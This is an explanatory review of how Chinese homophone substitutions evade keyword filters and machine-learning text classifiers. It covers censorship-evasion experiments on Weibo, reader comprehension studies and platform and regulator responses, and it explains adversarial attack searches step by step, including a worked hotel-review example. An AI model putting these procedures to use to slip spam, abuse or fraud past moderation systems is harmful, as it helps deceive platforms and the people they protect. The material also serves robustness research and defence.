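Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues took 608 posts that Weibo had censored and replaced the sensitive keywords. For each keyword, their program combined characters with the same pinyin, ignoring tones. It favoured common characters and picked at random from the 20 highest-scoring combinations, without checking whether the result was a real word. It also shortened keywords of four or five characters to two or three, so readers of those posts had to work out a word from part of its sound.

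The researchers recruited 22 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Three workers read each post, which gave 1,824 readings. The researchers told them that homophones had replaced some words, then asked them to identify the replacements, guess the originals, and say whether they had difficulty understanding the post.

For 605 of the 608 posts, at least two of the three workers reported no difficulty. This is the basis for the paper's claim that most readers understood 99% of the posts. The guesses give a less favourable picture:

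| Result | Share of the 1,824 readings |
|---|---|
| Reported difficulty | 2.9% |
| Found all the replacements | 33.8% |
| Found at least half the replacements | 65.8% |
| Guessed all the original keywords | 29.6% |
| Guessed at least half the original keywords | 59.8% |

In 733 readings, the worker guessed fewer than half of the original keywords. Workers reported difficulty in only 52 readings overall, so in at least 681 readings the worker missed most of the keywords but reported no difficulty. The scoring was also lenient, because a guess counted as correct if it contained the keyword or was part of it.

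Some of these workers may have understood the post well enough without the missing words. For example, a reader can tell that a post complains about an official without knowing which official. Others may have settled on a plausible but wrong interpretation. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because nobody asked the workers what the posts meant. Workers who recovered more of the original keywords were less likely to report confusion, so the self-reports are somewhat informative.

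Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues argue that real readers would do better than the workers, because the posts were up to five years old and the workers did not follow the people who wrote them. That is fair, but real readers also get no warning to look for homophones. The workers were warned and still found all the replacements in only a third of readings.

### Ratings of texts from automated attacks

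Zhang and colleagues asked 25 native speakers, aged around 24, to judge 50 texts that their program Argot had altered. They report that 84% found the texts readable and that 91% gave them the same label as the originals. The average score for preserving the meaning was 4.6 out of 5. The paper describes the percentages as shares of volunteers, but 91% of 25 is not a whole number, so at least that figure probably refers to individual answers.

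These results are weak evidence that readers can recover the meaning, because the volunteers saw the original next to each altered text. They could check the original to see what a strange character stood for instead of working it out. Argot also combines homophones with four other kinds of change, and the survey doesn't report results for each kind separately. Giving an altered text the same label as the original is an even easier test. If a hotel review calls a room dirty, noisy and 辣鸡, a reader can label it negative without decoding the last word.

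Two other studies do separate the kinds of change. Yang and colleagues had four annotators rate the readability of the sentences in CNTP from 1 (completely unreadable) to 5 (fully readable). For *Expanding Scope*, four volunteers used five-point scales to rate 30 texts from each attack for consistency (how well the original label still fitted the altered text) and fluency (how well the sentence held together).

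| Kind of change | Yang and colleagues: readability | *Expanding Scope*, shopping reviews: consistency / fluency | *Expanding Scope*, news: consistency / fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homophones | 4.2 | 4.44 / 4.31 | 4.43 / 3.57 |
| Full pinyin | 4.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Pinyin initials | 3.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Lookalikes | 3.7 | 3.75 / 3.31 | 3.90 / 3.73 |
| Synonyms from a dictionary of meanings | not tested | 2.94 / 2.69 | 3.10 / 3.07 |

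The order of the three sound-based scores in CNTP is plausible. Initials preserve the least information about the sound, and full pinyin, unlike a homophone, makes it obvious that something needs decoding.

Yang and colleagues discarded sentences that scored below 3, which raises the averages, but probably not by much. Applying eight kinds of change to 2,533 toxic sentences would make 20,264 altered sentences, and the finished collection has 20,087. Even if the 177 missing sentences all used pinyin initials and scored 1, including them would lower the average for pinyin initials only from 3.5 to about 3.3.

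A more serious problem is that the annotators probably knew the answers, because they also checked whether a language model had correctly picked out the toxic words in the original sentences. Each sentence also came in up to eight versions, so someone who had just read it in traditional characters would have had little trouble with the initials.

The ratings in *Expanding Scope* are useful because the changes could easily reverse a text's meaning. In one review, the program turned 不好 (bù hǎo, "not good") into 部好 (bù hǎo, "department good"). A reader who doesn't hear 不 in 部 loses the negation and may take the review for praise. The high consistency scores suggest that this rarely happened. But the sample was small, with four people and 30 texts, and the program had already used a language model to discard altered texts that differed too much from the original.

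Homophones received better ratings than lookalikes in *Expanding Scope* on every measure except fluency in the news texts, but they slowed readers more in the eye-tracking experiment. Both findings can hold because a reader may take longer over a homophone and still identify the right word. The eye-tracking experiment also used lookalikes that were very similar, such as 项 and 顶, whereas those in *Expanding Scope* only had to share a component, as 不 and 否 do.

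Wang and colleagues, who choose replacements by both sound and shape, evaluated their texts with two automatic measures instead of asking readers to rate them. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of two texts, and perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Neither can replace a reader's judgment, because a model that doesn't connect 辣鸡 with 垃圾 may produce a low similarity score even when a person would recover the meaning at once. Automatic measures can also miss a change in meaning. When Wang and colleagues tried altered texts on GPT-4, they had to remove some apparent successes by hand because the alteration had obviously changed the meaning.

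### What recovery depends on

The rest of the sentence can help a reader by showing that the visible word doesn't fit and by narrowing down what the intended word could be. Zheng and Wang (2022), in *Contextual Support for Less Salient Homophones and Pun Humor Appreciation*, studied homophones in puns. One of their sentences advertises a men's clinic that will solve "your 男题" (nántí, "male problems"), a pun on 难题 (nántí, difficult problems). In another version the clinic is a dentist's, so nothing explains why the writer used 男 (male).

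Before the main experiment, 45 students rated how readable the sentences were, apparently on a five-point scale. The puns averaged 3.91, about the same as sentences with the ordinary spelling, at 3.81. Sentences without the supporting word, like the dentist version, averaged 3.44. These are closer to a typical attack, because the replacement doesn't fit anything around it. Readers found them harder but still somewhat understandable.

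The hidden words in these puns were also easy to think of. When Zheng and Wang gave 30 other students only the pinyin, more than 90% came up with the hidden word first. Their eye-movement results suggest that readers recover such a word more easily than a less familiar one with the same sound. 垃圾 has this advantage because no other common word is pronounced laji, but someone who sounds out qizhong is more likely to think of 其中 (qízhōng, among them) than 期终 (qīzhōng, end of term).

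The number of changes should matter too, because each replacement removes a clue to the others. Two of the three Weibo posts that confused most of their readers had all their important keywords replaced, and both were about events from nearly two years before. But across the whole experiment, Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues found that neither the number of keywords nor their combined length significantly affected how many of them readers recovered. In *Expanding Scope*, the homophone attack changed 38% of the text in reviews and 50% in news, and fluency was lower for news. The extra changes may explain this, but so may other differences between the two kinds of text. Separating these explanations would require altering different shares of the same texts, which none of these studies did.

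Changing more words would make a reader less likely to recover all of them, even if each word were no harder to recover. If a text had four changed words and a reader had an 80% chance of recovering each one, independently of the others, the reader would recover all four about 41% of the time.

Conventional spellings are easier for readers to understand. People who often see 辣鸡 online know that it means rubbish without sounding it out, much as English speakers read "gr8" without decoding it. They would have to sound out a random alternative such as 拉级. No experiment described here compared familiar spellings with new ones, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

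Sounding out a word isn't always enough to understand it. Weibo users wrote 河蟹 (héxiè, river crab) for 和谐 (héxié, harmonize), which was itself slang for censorship. A newcomer could work out the pronunciation and arrive at "harmonize" without realizing that it referred to censorship. Initials depend even more on prior knowledge, and their average of 3.5 in CNTP may cover both abbreviations that everyone knows and others that the annotators had never seen.

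Most of the participants whose ages are known were young. Argot's volunteers were around 24, the participants in the eye-tracking experiment were 18 to 26, and those in the pun experiment had an average age of 22. People of that age are likely to type in pinyin and know current slang, so older readers may recover less of the meaning. This matters more to a spammer who wants to reach the general public than to someone writing for a group that already knows the substitutions.

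## What do homophones do to a keyword filter?

A homophone gets past a simple keyword filter because the filter compares characters and ignores sound. The platform can add the new spelling to its list, but many such spellings also appear by chance in innocent posts. In their 2015 study of Weibo, Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues tried to exploit this with a program that picks replacements a platform can't block without also blocking many of those posts.

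### Why exact matching fails

A keyword filter is the simplest kind of text classifier. It flags a text *x* if *x* contains any string from a list *L* of forbidden strings. It doesn't learn from examples or give a confidence score.

Computers store each character as a number, and the filter checks only whether the numbers are equal. In Unicode, the standard numbering, 垃 is 22,403 and 辣 is 36,771. If 垃圾 is on the list, changing either character evades the filter, so all 379 alternatives counted earlier get through, as do laji and lj. The attacker therefore doesn't need to query the filter or run a search procedure to find a substitution that works.

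Adding the substitutes to the blocklist can also block harmless posts. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the filter also matches a listed string inside longer words and across word boundaries. 拉机 is a meaningless substitute for 垃圾, but blocking it would catch every post that mentions a 拖拉机 (tuōlājī, tractor). Blocking 辣鸡 would catch restaurant reviews that praise the spicy chicken. 蜡寄 hardly ever occurs by accident, so a platform can block it and lose almost no legitimate posts. If the platform keeps updating its filter, the best substitutes for evading it are therefore those whose characters often appear side by side in ordinary text.

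### How users came to write by sound

Wordplay on sound is much older than the internet in China, but keyword filters gave people a new reason to use it. PEN International's statement *China* (2024) traces the best-known case, 河蟹 (river crab), to the slogan 和谐社会 (héxié shèhuì, harmonious society), which the Communist Party began promoting in 2004. Users began to say that a deleted post had been "harmonized", and this led to the similar-sounding river crab spelling.

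Readers can easily understand a substitute spelling that everyone knows, but censors can also easily add it to a keyword list. PEN International notes that censors block harmless words once they become popular references to a sensitive subject, such as the Chinese name of Winnie the Pooh. That name is not a homophone, but a platform can block a popular homophone in the same way. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues cite an experiment by B. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2014) that compared aliases invented by people with aliases generated by a program. The human aliases were more entertaining, but an automatic decoder found them more easily.

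Some expressions are hard to block even when the censors know them. Liu Lipeng, a former Weibo censor, gives the example of "lying flat" in Radio Free Asia's *China launches crackdown on 'unauthorized' use of language*. The phrase is popular slang, but people also use it literally.

Many users say they write this way because of the filters. China Digital Times translated comments that Weibo users posted in October 2024, after the authorities announced a campaign against irregular language. One wrote, "There are too many 'sensitive words,' so we use homophones instead." Another asked the platforms to publish their lists of blocked words.

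### The 2015 algorithm

Weibo does not publish its list of banned keywords, so Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues had to guess what was on it. They started with 4,441 censored posts collected by Freeweibo, a website that tracks deletions on Weibo, and extracted every string of two, three or four characters. After dropping the rarest strings, they scored the rest by tf-idf, which here is high for strings that are frequent in the censored posts but rare in a set of 11.7 million posts from Weibo's public timeline. They kept the top tenth and added 43 popular search terms from Freeweibo.

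This produced 422 keywords, which appeared in the censored posts in 608 different combinations. The experiments, including the reading test described earlier, used the newest post with each combination. Some of the 422 keywords may never have been on Weibo's list, because a string can be typical of censored posts without being the reason for their removal.

To find replacements, the program sorts 12,166 characters into 419 groups by pronunciation, ignoring tone. Within each group, it gives every character *c* a percentile *p(c)* according to how often the character appears on Weibo. The score of a replacement is the sum of its characters' percentiles:

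*score(c₁c₂…cₙ) = p(c₁) + p(c₂) + … + p(cₙ)*

A string's score is the sum of its characters' percentiles within their groups, so a character at the 90th percentile followed by one at the 80th scores 170. Each replacement is picked at random from the keyword's 20 highest-scoring strings. Common characters are familiar to readers and more likely to appear together by chance in innocent posts.

The program counts a character with several readings equally under each one, so 给, which is very common as gěi, also ranks high among the characters pronounced ji.

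The program chooses replacements at random because, if it always used the best one, the platform would have only one new string to list per keyword. But randomness alone adds little protection. Anyone with the program and a similar collection of posts can work out the same 20 strings per keyword, and the 422 keywords produce only 8,400 in all, which is a manageable blocklist. The method relies on such a list also blocking innocent posts. The program therefore shortens replacements of four or five characters, since long strings rarely occur by accident and a platform could block them with little harm to other users.

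### What happened to the posts

The researchers opened 12 new Weibo accounts and posted each of the 608 texts twice, once with the original keywords and once with homophones. They used a separate account to check every minute for 48 hours whether each post was still visible.

| Outcome | Original posts | Altered posts |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Refused at once | 7 | 10 |
| Became visible to others | 552 | 576 |
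| Deleted within 48 hours while the account was still active | 31 | 177 |
| No longer visible after 48 hours, for any reason | 226 | 239 |
| Average life of the deleted posts | 1.3 hours | 3.94 hours |

After 48 hours, 41% of the published posts in each group had disappeared, so the homophones did not improve a post's chance of surviving. The paper's main claim is that the homophones delayed deletion, since altered posts lasted three times as long.

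That comparison is weaker than it looks because it includes only the posts in the fourth row of the table. Weibo deleted 31% of the published altered posts individually but only 6% of the originals, a significant difference. The other 195 originals and 62 altered posts that disappeared were apparently lost when Weibo blocked or froze six of the 12 accounts. The 1.3-hour average therefore leaves out 86% of the originals that disappeared. The paper does not explain how the researchers divided the posts among the accounts, so the two averages may not be comparable. The lifetimes of the altered posts also varied widely (standard deviation 5.51 hours), so a few long-lived posts may have raised their average.

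The experiment is also a poor test of the keyword filter. Weibo refused only seven of the 608 originals outright, and more than 90% became visible. Either many of the keywords were not on the filter's list, or Weibo applied it less strictly to these accounts. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues suggest that the censors cared less about new accounts without followers and about old news. They found that Weibo removed posts about recent events more often, which supports the explanation about old news.

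Altered posts became visible slightly more often, and the paper reports this difference as statistically significant. But the number of altered posts that never appeared is 46 in the paper's text, while its table implies 32. The smaller number is probably right, because it agrees with the later counts. With 46, the difference could be due to chance.

### The cost of blocking every homophone

To estimate what a defence would cost, the researchers counted how often the replacements occur in the 11.7 million public posts. The average was 5,510 posts per keyword. Weibo users wrote about 100 million posts a day at the time, so each keyword would produce

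*100,000,000 × 5,510 / 11,712,617 ≈ 47,000*

innocent matches a day. For 422 keywords, that makes nearly 20 million, or about 20% of all posts. Blocking them automatically would wreck the service for ordinary users.

Alternatively, people could check the matches. At 50 posts a minute, the paper's figure for an efficient censor, checking 47,000 posts a day for one keyword would take more than 15 hours. Checking all 422 keywords would take about 6,600 hours a day, the work of over 800 people on eight-hour shifts.

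These figures are rough and may be too high or too low. According to the procedure in the paper, 47,000 is the average for a single replacement. A platform that listed all 20 replacements for a keyword would then have about 940,000 matches a day for that keyword. Across 422 keywords, that is almost 400 million matches, four times the number of posts, so many posts must match several keywords and be counted more than once.

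An average also doesn't distinguish strings like 拉机 from strings like 蜡寄. If a few very common strings cause most of the innocent matches, the platform can have people check matches for those strings and block the rest automatically. The paper does not show how the matches are distributed across strings, so the reviewing time this mixed defence would need is unknown, but it could be far below 15 hours per keyword.

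### What the regulator has said since

Weibo announced a crackdown on homophones and "misspelled" words on 13 July 2022, according to Language Log's *"Grass Mud Horse" and other homophonic puns threatened with extinction*. On 11 October 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and the Ministry of Education began a campaign against irregular language online. *Regulators launch campaign targeting misuse of language online* (Jiang, 2024) reports that the campaign's stated aim is a healthy online environment for minors.

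The announcement, reproduced in Language Log's *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation*, focuses on prominent places such as trending lists and homepages. It targets distortions of "sound, form and meaning" (音、形、义), invented jargon and the overuse of obscure expressions. It does not use the word "homophone", but Radio Free Asia and China Digital Times both took it to include homophones. According to the commentator 木须虫, a separate Ministry of Education notice to schools explicitly told teachers and pupils to avoid improper "homophone characters" (谐音字) in formal writing and public places.

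In June 2026, the regulator began a three-month campaign against misleading account names. Its notice, printed in full in 新京报's *中央网信办：即日起，开展为期3个月的“清朗·整治账号名称信息乱象”专项行动* (2026), lists the use of homophones, obscure words and emoji to mock or insult others in a name, profile picture or description. Accounts that break the rules face penalties ranging from a deadline for correction to closure.

The regulator, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2026), published a draft law against online abuse for comment on 29 July 2026. To detect abuse, Article 13 would require platforms to keep libraries of typical features and sample cases, and to combine artificial intelligence with human review. The article does not mention homophones, but a library of known cases would be more useful against fixed spellings such as 辣鸡 than against new ones.

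None of these measures bans homophones outright. The 2026 notice concerns malicious uses, so a platform still has to distinguish an insult from a joke or a typing error, which a list of strings can't do.

### From keyword lists to learned classifiers

Large platforms no longer rely on keywords alone. In September 2026, the video platform Douyin announced that some users were using "homophone variants" (谐音变体) and coded language to steer buyers to sales elsewhere. 环球网's *抖音公告：下架、禁言、封禁* (2026) reprints the notice, which describes a combination of patrols, automatic models, human review and user reports.

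RedNote (Xiaohongshu) gave a similar account of its fight against illegal stock tips. In *荐股藏进“取件码”和藏头诗，金融黑灰产开始和平台算法斗智*, the reporter 刘 (2026) describes how spammers changed their wording after the platform introduced keyword rules. They disguised contact details as parcel collection codes and hid tips in the first characters of the lines of a poem. RedNote now uses large language models to read a post together with its comments and the account's other activity. It still employs human reviewers for finance. Some legitimate writers have complained that the system wrongly blocked their posts. Neither platform reports how often its models miss a homophone.

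Homophone substitutions that are certain to get past a keyword list may fail against a learned classifier, because it uses the whole text. After 垃圾 becomes 辣鸡, the other words may still lead the classifier to the right label. An attacker therefore needs to search for substitutions that change the label. The 2015 program doesn't do this search. It takes its keywords as given and chooses replacements based on how common their characters are.

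The cost estimate also doesn't apply directly to a classifier that uses context. It assumes that the platform must block every match or pay someone to read it, but such a classifier can often tell whether 辣鸡 means "spicy chicken" or stands for 垃圾 ("garbage"). This would greatly reduce the number of posts that people have to check, but only if the classifier can connect the new spelling with the old word.

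Of the advantages homophones offer, the extra time a post stays up may carry over best. Where people review posts after publication, a post that passes the automatic check can reach readers until someone removes it, and a few hours may be enough for a spammer.

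## How does an automated attack find the substitutions that fool a classifier?

An automated attack finds effective substitutions by trial and error. It measures how much the classifier relies on each word, tries same-sounding replacements for the most important words, and keeps the ones that most reduce the classifier's confidence in the correct label. It stops when the label changes. This can take about a dozen queries to the classifier for a short review. Later methods search more widely and alter fewer characters, but some need thousands of queries per text.

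### Why a classifier misreads same-sounding text

A learned classifier looks up each character or word in a fixed vocabulary, where every entry has a vector, the list of learned numbers described earlier. 色 (sè, colour) and 涩 (sè, astringent) sound the same, but their vectors may be unrelated because the characters appear in different words, such as 颜色 (colour) and 特色 (speciality) for 色 and 苦涩 (bitter) for 涩.

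*Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that the programs that divide Chinese text into vocabulary entries usually treat each character as indivisible. One version of the paper's alternative first spells out each character's pronunciation, which gives homophones the same code.

With the usual design, a substitution can remove evidence for the correct label. *Expanding Scope* gives the example of a review complaining that a phone was prone to 死机 (sǐjī, crashing). After the attack replaced that word with 四机 (sìjī, "four machine"), the classifier went from 95% confident that the review was negative to 84% confident that it was positive. In a headline about an Olympic champion's visit to Macau, the attack replaced only the character for Macau. The predicted topic changed from Hong Kong and Macau politics to sport, presumably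 because "Olympic champion" was now the strongest clue.

The replacement can also add evidence for the wrong class. In a sentence about the spirit of the New Year, the attack changed 应 (yīng), the first character of 应该 (should), to 赢 (yíng, win), and the predicted topic changed from culture to sport.

Replacing certain characters almost always changes the label. *Expanding Scope* credits *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers* (2020) with first reporting this pattern. 不 (not) is one of these characters because it strongly indicates a negative review.

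Giving a classifier pronunciation information does little by itself to stop these attacks. Liu and colleagues added pinyin to a character-based classifier and attacked it with sound-based replacements only. The attack succeeded 65.4% of the time, compared with 70.1% without the pinyin. One possible reason is that the classifier was trained on correctly written texts, where the characters alone were enough to classify the text, so it had little need to learn from their sound.

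### Reading by word or by character

A word-based classifier is also vulnerable because it depends on a segmentation program to find the words. 死机 is one word, but the program will probably split 四机 into "four" and "machine". If the program keeps an invented string such as 拉机 whole, the string is unlikely to be in the classifier's vocabulary. Classifiers typically give all words outside their vocabulary the same vector, so the original meaning is lost.

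A substituted character can also combine with its neighbours to form a different word. In 服务全不好 ("the service is all bad"), replacing 不 (bù) with 部 (bù) gives 服务全部好 ("the service is all good"), because 全部 means "all". This would mislead a reader too, so it isn't a valid adversarial example, but a program that checks only whether the label changed would count it as a success.

Character-based classifiers avoid segmentation. They include those built on the Chinese version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that researchers often adapt for classification. Such a classifier has a vector for each character in 拉机, although neither vector represents the meaning "rubbish". *Is Word Segmentation Necessary for Deep Learning of Chinese Representations?* (2019) found that character-based models consistently did better than word-based ones across four tasks, even on ordinary text, and attributed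 this to the many rare words, which leave more gaps in a word-based vocabulary.

Liu and colleagues conclude that character-based classifiers are also harder to attack, but their results depend on what the attacker knows about the classifier. When their program Argot attacked sentiment classifiers as black boxes, it had to alter 13–14% of the characters to fool the character-based ones and only 9% to fool the word-based ones. When it had access to the classifiers' inner workings, it had to alter less for the character-based ones (10%) than for the word-based ones (12–13%). The two settings aren't fully equivalent, because in the second Argot selected single characters instead of words when it attacked a character-based classifier. All these attacks combined sound-based substitutions with other kinds of change.

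Full-pinyin substitution causes a different problem because it replaces Chinese characters with letters. A classifier may treat laji, the pinyin for 垃圾, as one entry or several, depending on its vocabulary. It will have learned the vectors for those entries largely from English words, brand names and abbreviations. Neither Argot nor the program in *Expanding Scope* uses full-pinyin substitution.

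### The standard procedure

Most published attacks on Chinese classifiers follow a method first developed for English. Trying every combination of replacements is possible only for very short texts. A text with *n* words and *T* possible replacements for each word has *(T + 1)ⁿ − 1* altered versions. For 20 words with three replacements each, that is about a trillion.

The standard procedure, called greedy search with word-importance ranking, tests only a tiny fraction of them:

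1. Segment the text into words. Both Argot and *Expanding Scope* use Jieba, a free segmentation program.
2. Submit the original text and record the classifier's confidence in the correct label.
3. Delete one word, submit the rest and record the confidence again. Repeat this for every word.
4. Rank the words by how far the confidence fell without them.
5. Take the top word, submit a version of the text with each of its candidates, and keep the version with the lowest confidence.
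6. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, keep that replacement and go on to the next word.

Let *P(y | x)* be the classifier's confidence in the correct label *y* for text *x*, and let *x₋ᵢ* be the text without its *i*th word, *wᵢ*. The importance of that word is

*I(wᵢ) = P(y | x) − P(y | x₋ᵢ)*

The attack scores an altered text *xₐ* in the same way, by the fall in confidence, *P(y | x) − P(y | xₐ)*. For a targeted attack, Argot instead measures the rise in confidence in the label the attacker wants.

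*Expanding Scope* replaces each word with a marker for "unknown word" instead of deleting it, and scores the word as 1 minus the remaining confidence. For the same altered texts, this score would rank the words in the same order as the previous formula, because the two differ only by a constant.

The two programs also differ in how they use the ranking. *Expanding Scope* goes through the ranked words once and keeps one replacement per word. Argot tries changes to each important word in turn, keeps only the best altered text from the whole pass, and starts another pass from that text. This lets it compare replacements for different words before choosing one, but it has to test many of them again.

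Both need a way to limit the candidates. Testing all 379 alternatives for 垃圾 counted earlier would take 379 queries for that one word. *Expanding Scope* therefore picks a few characters at random from those with the same pinyin. It also skips function words such as "but" and "I" and never changes the same word twice.

Some label changes are not real successes. *Expanding Scope* acknowledges that its program sometimes picks the wrong reading of a character, and the attack still counts as a success if the label changes.

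### A worked attack

An example hotel review, 酒店很垃圾，早餐也难吃 ("The hotel is rubbish, and the breakfast tastes bad too"), has six words: 酒店 (hotel), 很 (very), 垃圾 (rubbish), 早餐 (breakfast), 也 (also) and 难吃 (nánchī, bad-tasting). The confidence scores below are invented for illustration.

The program submits the original review, and the classifier labels it negative with a confidence of 0.94. The program then deletes each word in turn.

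| Deleted word | Confidence in "negative" (invented) | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| 垃圾 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| 难吃 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 很 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| 酒店 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| 也 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| 早餐 | 0.95 | −0.01 |

This has taken seven queries, one for the original and six for the deletions. 垃圾 ranks first, so the program tries three replacements for it, keeps the best one, and then tries three for 难吃.

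| Replacement tested | Confidence in "negative" (invented) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 垃圾 → 辣鸡 | 0.66 | Keep: lowest of the three |
| 垃圾 → 拉机 | 0.73 | Discard |
| 垃圾 → 蜡寄 | 0.75 | Discard |
| 辣鸡 kept, 难吃 → 南吃 (nánchī, "south eat") | 0.45 | Keep: label is now positive |
| 辣鸡 kept, 难吃 → 男吃 (nánchī, "man eat") | 0.52 | Discard |
| 辣鸡 kept, 难吃 → 难迟 (nánchí, "hard late") | 0.58 | Discard |

The final text is 酒店很辣鸡，早餐也南吃. The attack took 13 queries and changed three of the ten characters, a perturbation rate of 30%. A program that stopped at the first replacement to change the label would have needed 11 queries, because the attack tested 南吃 before the other two replacements.

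With three candidates for each of the six words, there are 4,095 altered versions of this review. The greedy procedure can never need more than 25 queries, because it tests each word once by deletion and three times by replacement. In general, the maximum is

*1 + n + nT*

The cost therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text.

### What the ranking misses

Deleting a word shows how much the classifier relies on it, but not whether any homophone will fool the classifier. The top-ranked word may have only one or two candidate replacements, none of which work. The ranking also fails when two words are redundant. If either of two harsh words is enough to make a review look clearly negative, deleting one barely changes the classifier's confidence, so both rank low. Once the program has replaced one, the other becomes crucial, but the program still uses the ranking it computed from the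 original text.

Wang and colleagues similarly object that the importance of each word changes during the attack, so a program that follows a fixed order replaces too many words.

One response is to improve the ranking. *AdaptiveWordBug* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues) combines several importance scores and adjusts the weight of each to the text. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to predict the word at each position and measure how widely its predictions vary. They combine this measure with the confidence scores to decide which words to change first.

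The ranking may matter less than its central role suggests. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared search methods on English texts, using the same candidate substitutions for each method. The table gives the results for a BERT classifier and synonyms from the dictionary WordNet. Query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Search method | Film reviews: queries | Film reviews: success | Longer Yelp reviews: queries | Longer Yelp reviews: success | Yelp: words changed |
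|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 24 | 53.4% | 118 | 53.9% | 11.2% |
| Ranked by deletion | 40 | 54.0% | 238 | 54.3% | 9.4% |
| Greedy search over all words | 69 | 59.4% | 1,480 | 63.2% | 4.8% |
| Beam search, eight texts kept | 303 | 65.8% | 9,674 | 67.3% | 4.5% |

Here, ranking the words reduced the number of changes but hardly improved the success rate over choosing words at random. With a different source of synonyms, ranking raised the success rate on the Yelp reviews from 72% to 92%. Homophones might behave differently because, unlike synonyms, they usually don't keep much of the original word's written context.

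An attacker with access to the classifier's inner workings can skip the deletion queries and rank all the words with a single calculation of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the classifier's confidence is to each word's vector. On the Yelp reviews, this cut the average number of queries from 238 to 94, but the success rate stayed about the same, at 53.7%.

### Beam search

Greedy search over all words, the third method in the table, does not rank the words first. It tests every candidate for every word, makes the single best change, and then tests all the remaining words again. In the hotel review, it would run 18 tests in the first round and 15 in the second. With one more query for the original text, it would take 34 queries to find the text that the ranked search found with 13.

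A greedy search can still fail by committing to a substitution too early. Suppose that 辣鸡 lowers the classifier's confidence most at first, but only 拉机, together with some later replacement, would change the label. The search misses that combination because it has already discarded 拉机.

Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the best *b* texts after each round instead of one. With *b* = 2, the program would take the two best versions of the hotel review into the second round and test 15 changes to each, which brings the total to 49 queries. The maximum cost grows roughly in proportion to

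*b × n² × T*

Doubling a text's length can therefore quadruple the number of queries, whereas it doubles the number for ranked search. In the English tests, moving from greedy to beam search on Yelp reviews raised the success rate by four percentage points but took more than six times as many queries. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranked search for longer ones.

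*Chinese Adversarial Examples Generation Based on Adaptive Beam Search Algorithm* (Xia and Zhang, 2025) adapts the method to Chinese. Its program, BSCA, scores how far each replacement departs from the original character, based on how characters are built and pronounced, and uses these scores to construct the candidate set. It then runs an improved beam search under strict limits on how much of the text and its meaning may change. This search can consider combinations that a greedy search would have abandoned.

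Xia and Zhang also report that their attack needs fewer queries than the methods they compared it with. A beam search normally needs more queries than a ranked greedy search, but a selective candidate set could offset this, since halving *T* halves the number of tests in every round.

### The immune algorithm

ISSC, the program by Wang and colleagues, changes both the candidates and the search. Its sound-shape code ranks replacements by how closely they match the original in sound and appearance. In one news text, *Expanding Scope* replaced the first character of 气象台 (qìxiàngtái, weather station) with 其 (qí, its), while ISSC used 乞 (qǐ, beg), which also looks like 气. The classifier was 76% confident in the wrong label after the first replacement and 77% after the second, but a reader may not notice the second.

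The search is modelled loosely on the immune system. It starts with 40 copies of the text, each with one randomly chosen word replaced, and improves them over at most 30 rounds. It scores each copy *x* by

*S(x) = 1 − P(y | x) − 0.5 × ρ(x)*

The first part, *1 − P(y | x)*, rises as the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. The last part penalizes similarity through *ρ(x)*, the share of the 40 copies that differ from *x* in at most three words.

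For example, suppose one copy reduces the confidence to 0.60 and resembles a quarter of the group. Its score is 0.40 − 0.125 = 0.275. A second copy reduces the confidence to 0.55 but resembles 80% of the group, so it scores only 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05. The program ranks the first copy higher because its combination of substitutions is less common in the group. At the start, however, the penalty doesn't affect the ranking. Each copy has only one changed word, so any two copies differ in at most two words, and all receive the same penalty.

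In each round, the program makes five duplicates of every copy in the top half. Each duplicate has a 70% chance of receiving another random replacement, and the program keeps the best of the five. In a step called vaccination, each word in the bottom half's copies has a 50% chance of changing to match the word at that position in the best text found so far. The search ends when the best text changes the classifier's label.

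This avoids a fixed word order, and replacements that work well together can spread through the group. One reviewer complained that a laptop was a bit heavy, possibly because of its large hard disk. Argot changed two characters to make the classifier label the review positive. ISSC changed only one, turning 原故 (yuángù, reason) into 愿故 (yuàngù, "wish reason"). Because 原故 expresses no opinion, a person trying to disguise the complaint probably wouldn't have chosen to change it.

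A single example doesn't show whether the search or the candidates made the difference. Yoo and colleagues criticize earlier studies for changing both at once. Wang and colleagues tested three searches against BERT with the same sound-shape candidates. On a news collection and a sentiment collection, the deletion-based search altered 22–23% of the characters, while the immune algorithm altered 13–14% and had a success rate six to eight percentage points higher. Particle swarm optimization, which also improves a group of texts over many rounds, altered 17–18% and had about the same success rate as the deletion-based search. The immune algorithm's gain therefore doesn't seem to come just from searching with a group of texts.

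The price is a large number of queries:

| Method | Average queries per text | Average time per text |
|---|---|---|
| *Expanding Scope* | 164 | 57 seconds |
| Argot | 221 | 7 seconds |
| Particle swarm optimization | 2,931 | 245 seconds |
| ISSC | 3,707 | 60 seconds |

ISSC used about 23 times as many queries as *Expanding Scope* and 17 times as many as Argot. When researchers ran the classifier on their own computer, ISSC still took hardly longer than *Expanding Scope*, so the extra queries added little time. They would matter much more against an online service that charges for queries or limits them.

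Some attacks also need far more queries than the averages suggest. ISSC made 7,334 queries per text when attacking BERT on news texts. Thirty full rounds would need at most 3,640 queries if the program tested each new copy once, so it probably tests several candidates for each random replacement. Vaccination reduces the number of queries. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with random restarts, the number rose by about a third, while the success rate fell by about one percentage point or less.

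### When the classifier returns only a label

All these searches need confidence scores. If the hotel classifier returned only labels, all six deletions would produce "negative", and the program could not rank them. Replacing 垃圾 with 辣鸡 would also appear to have no effect, although it brought the review closer to the boundary.

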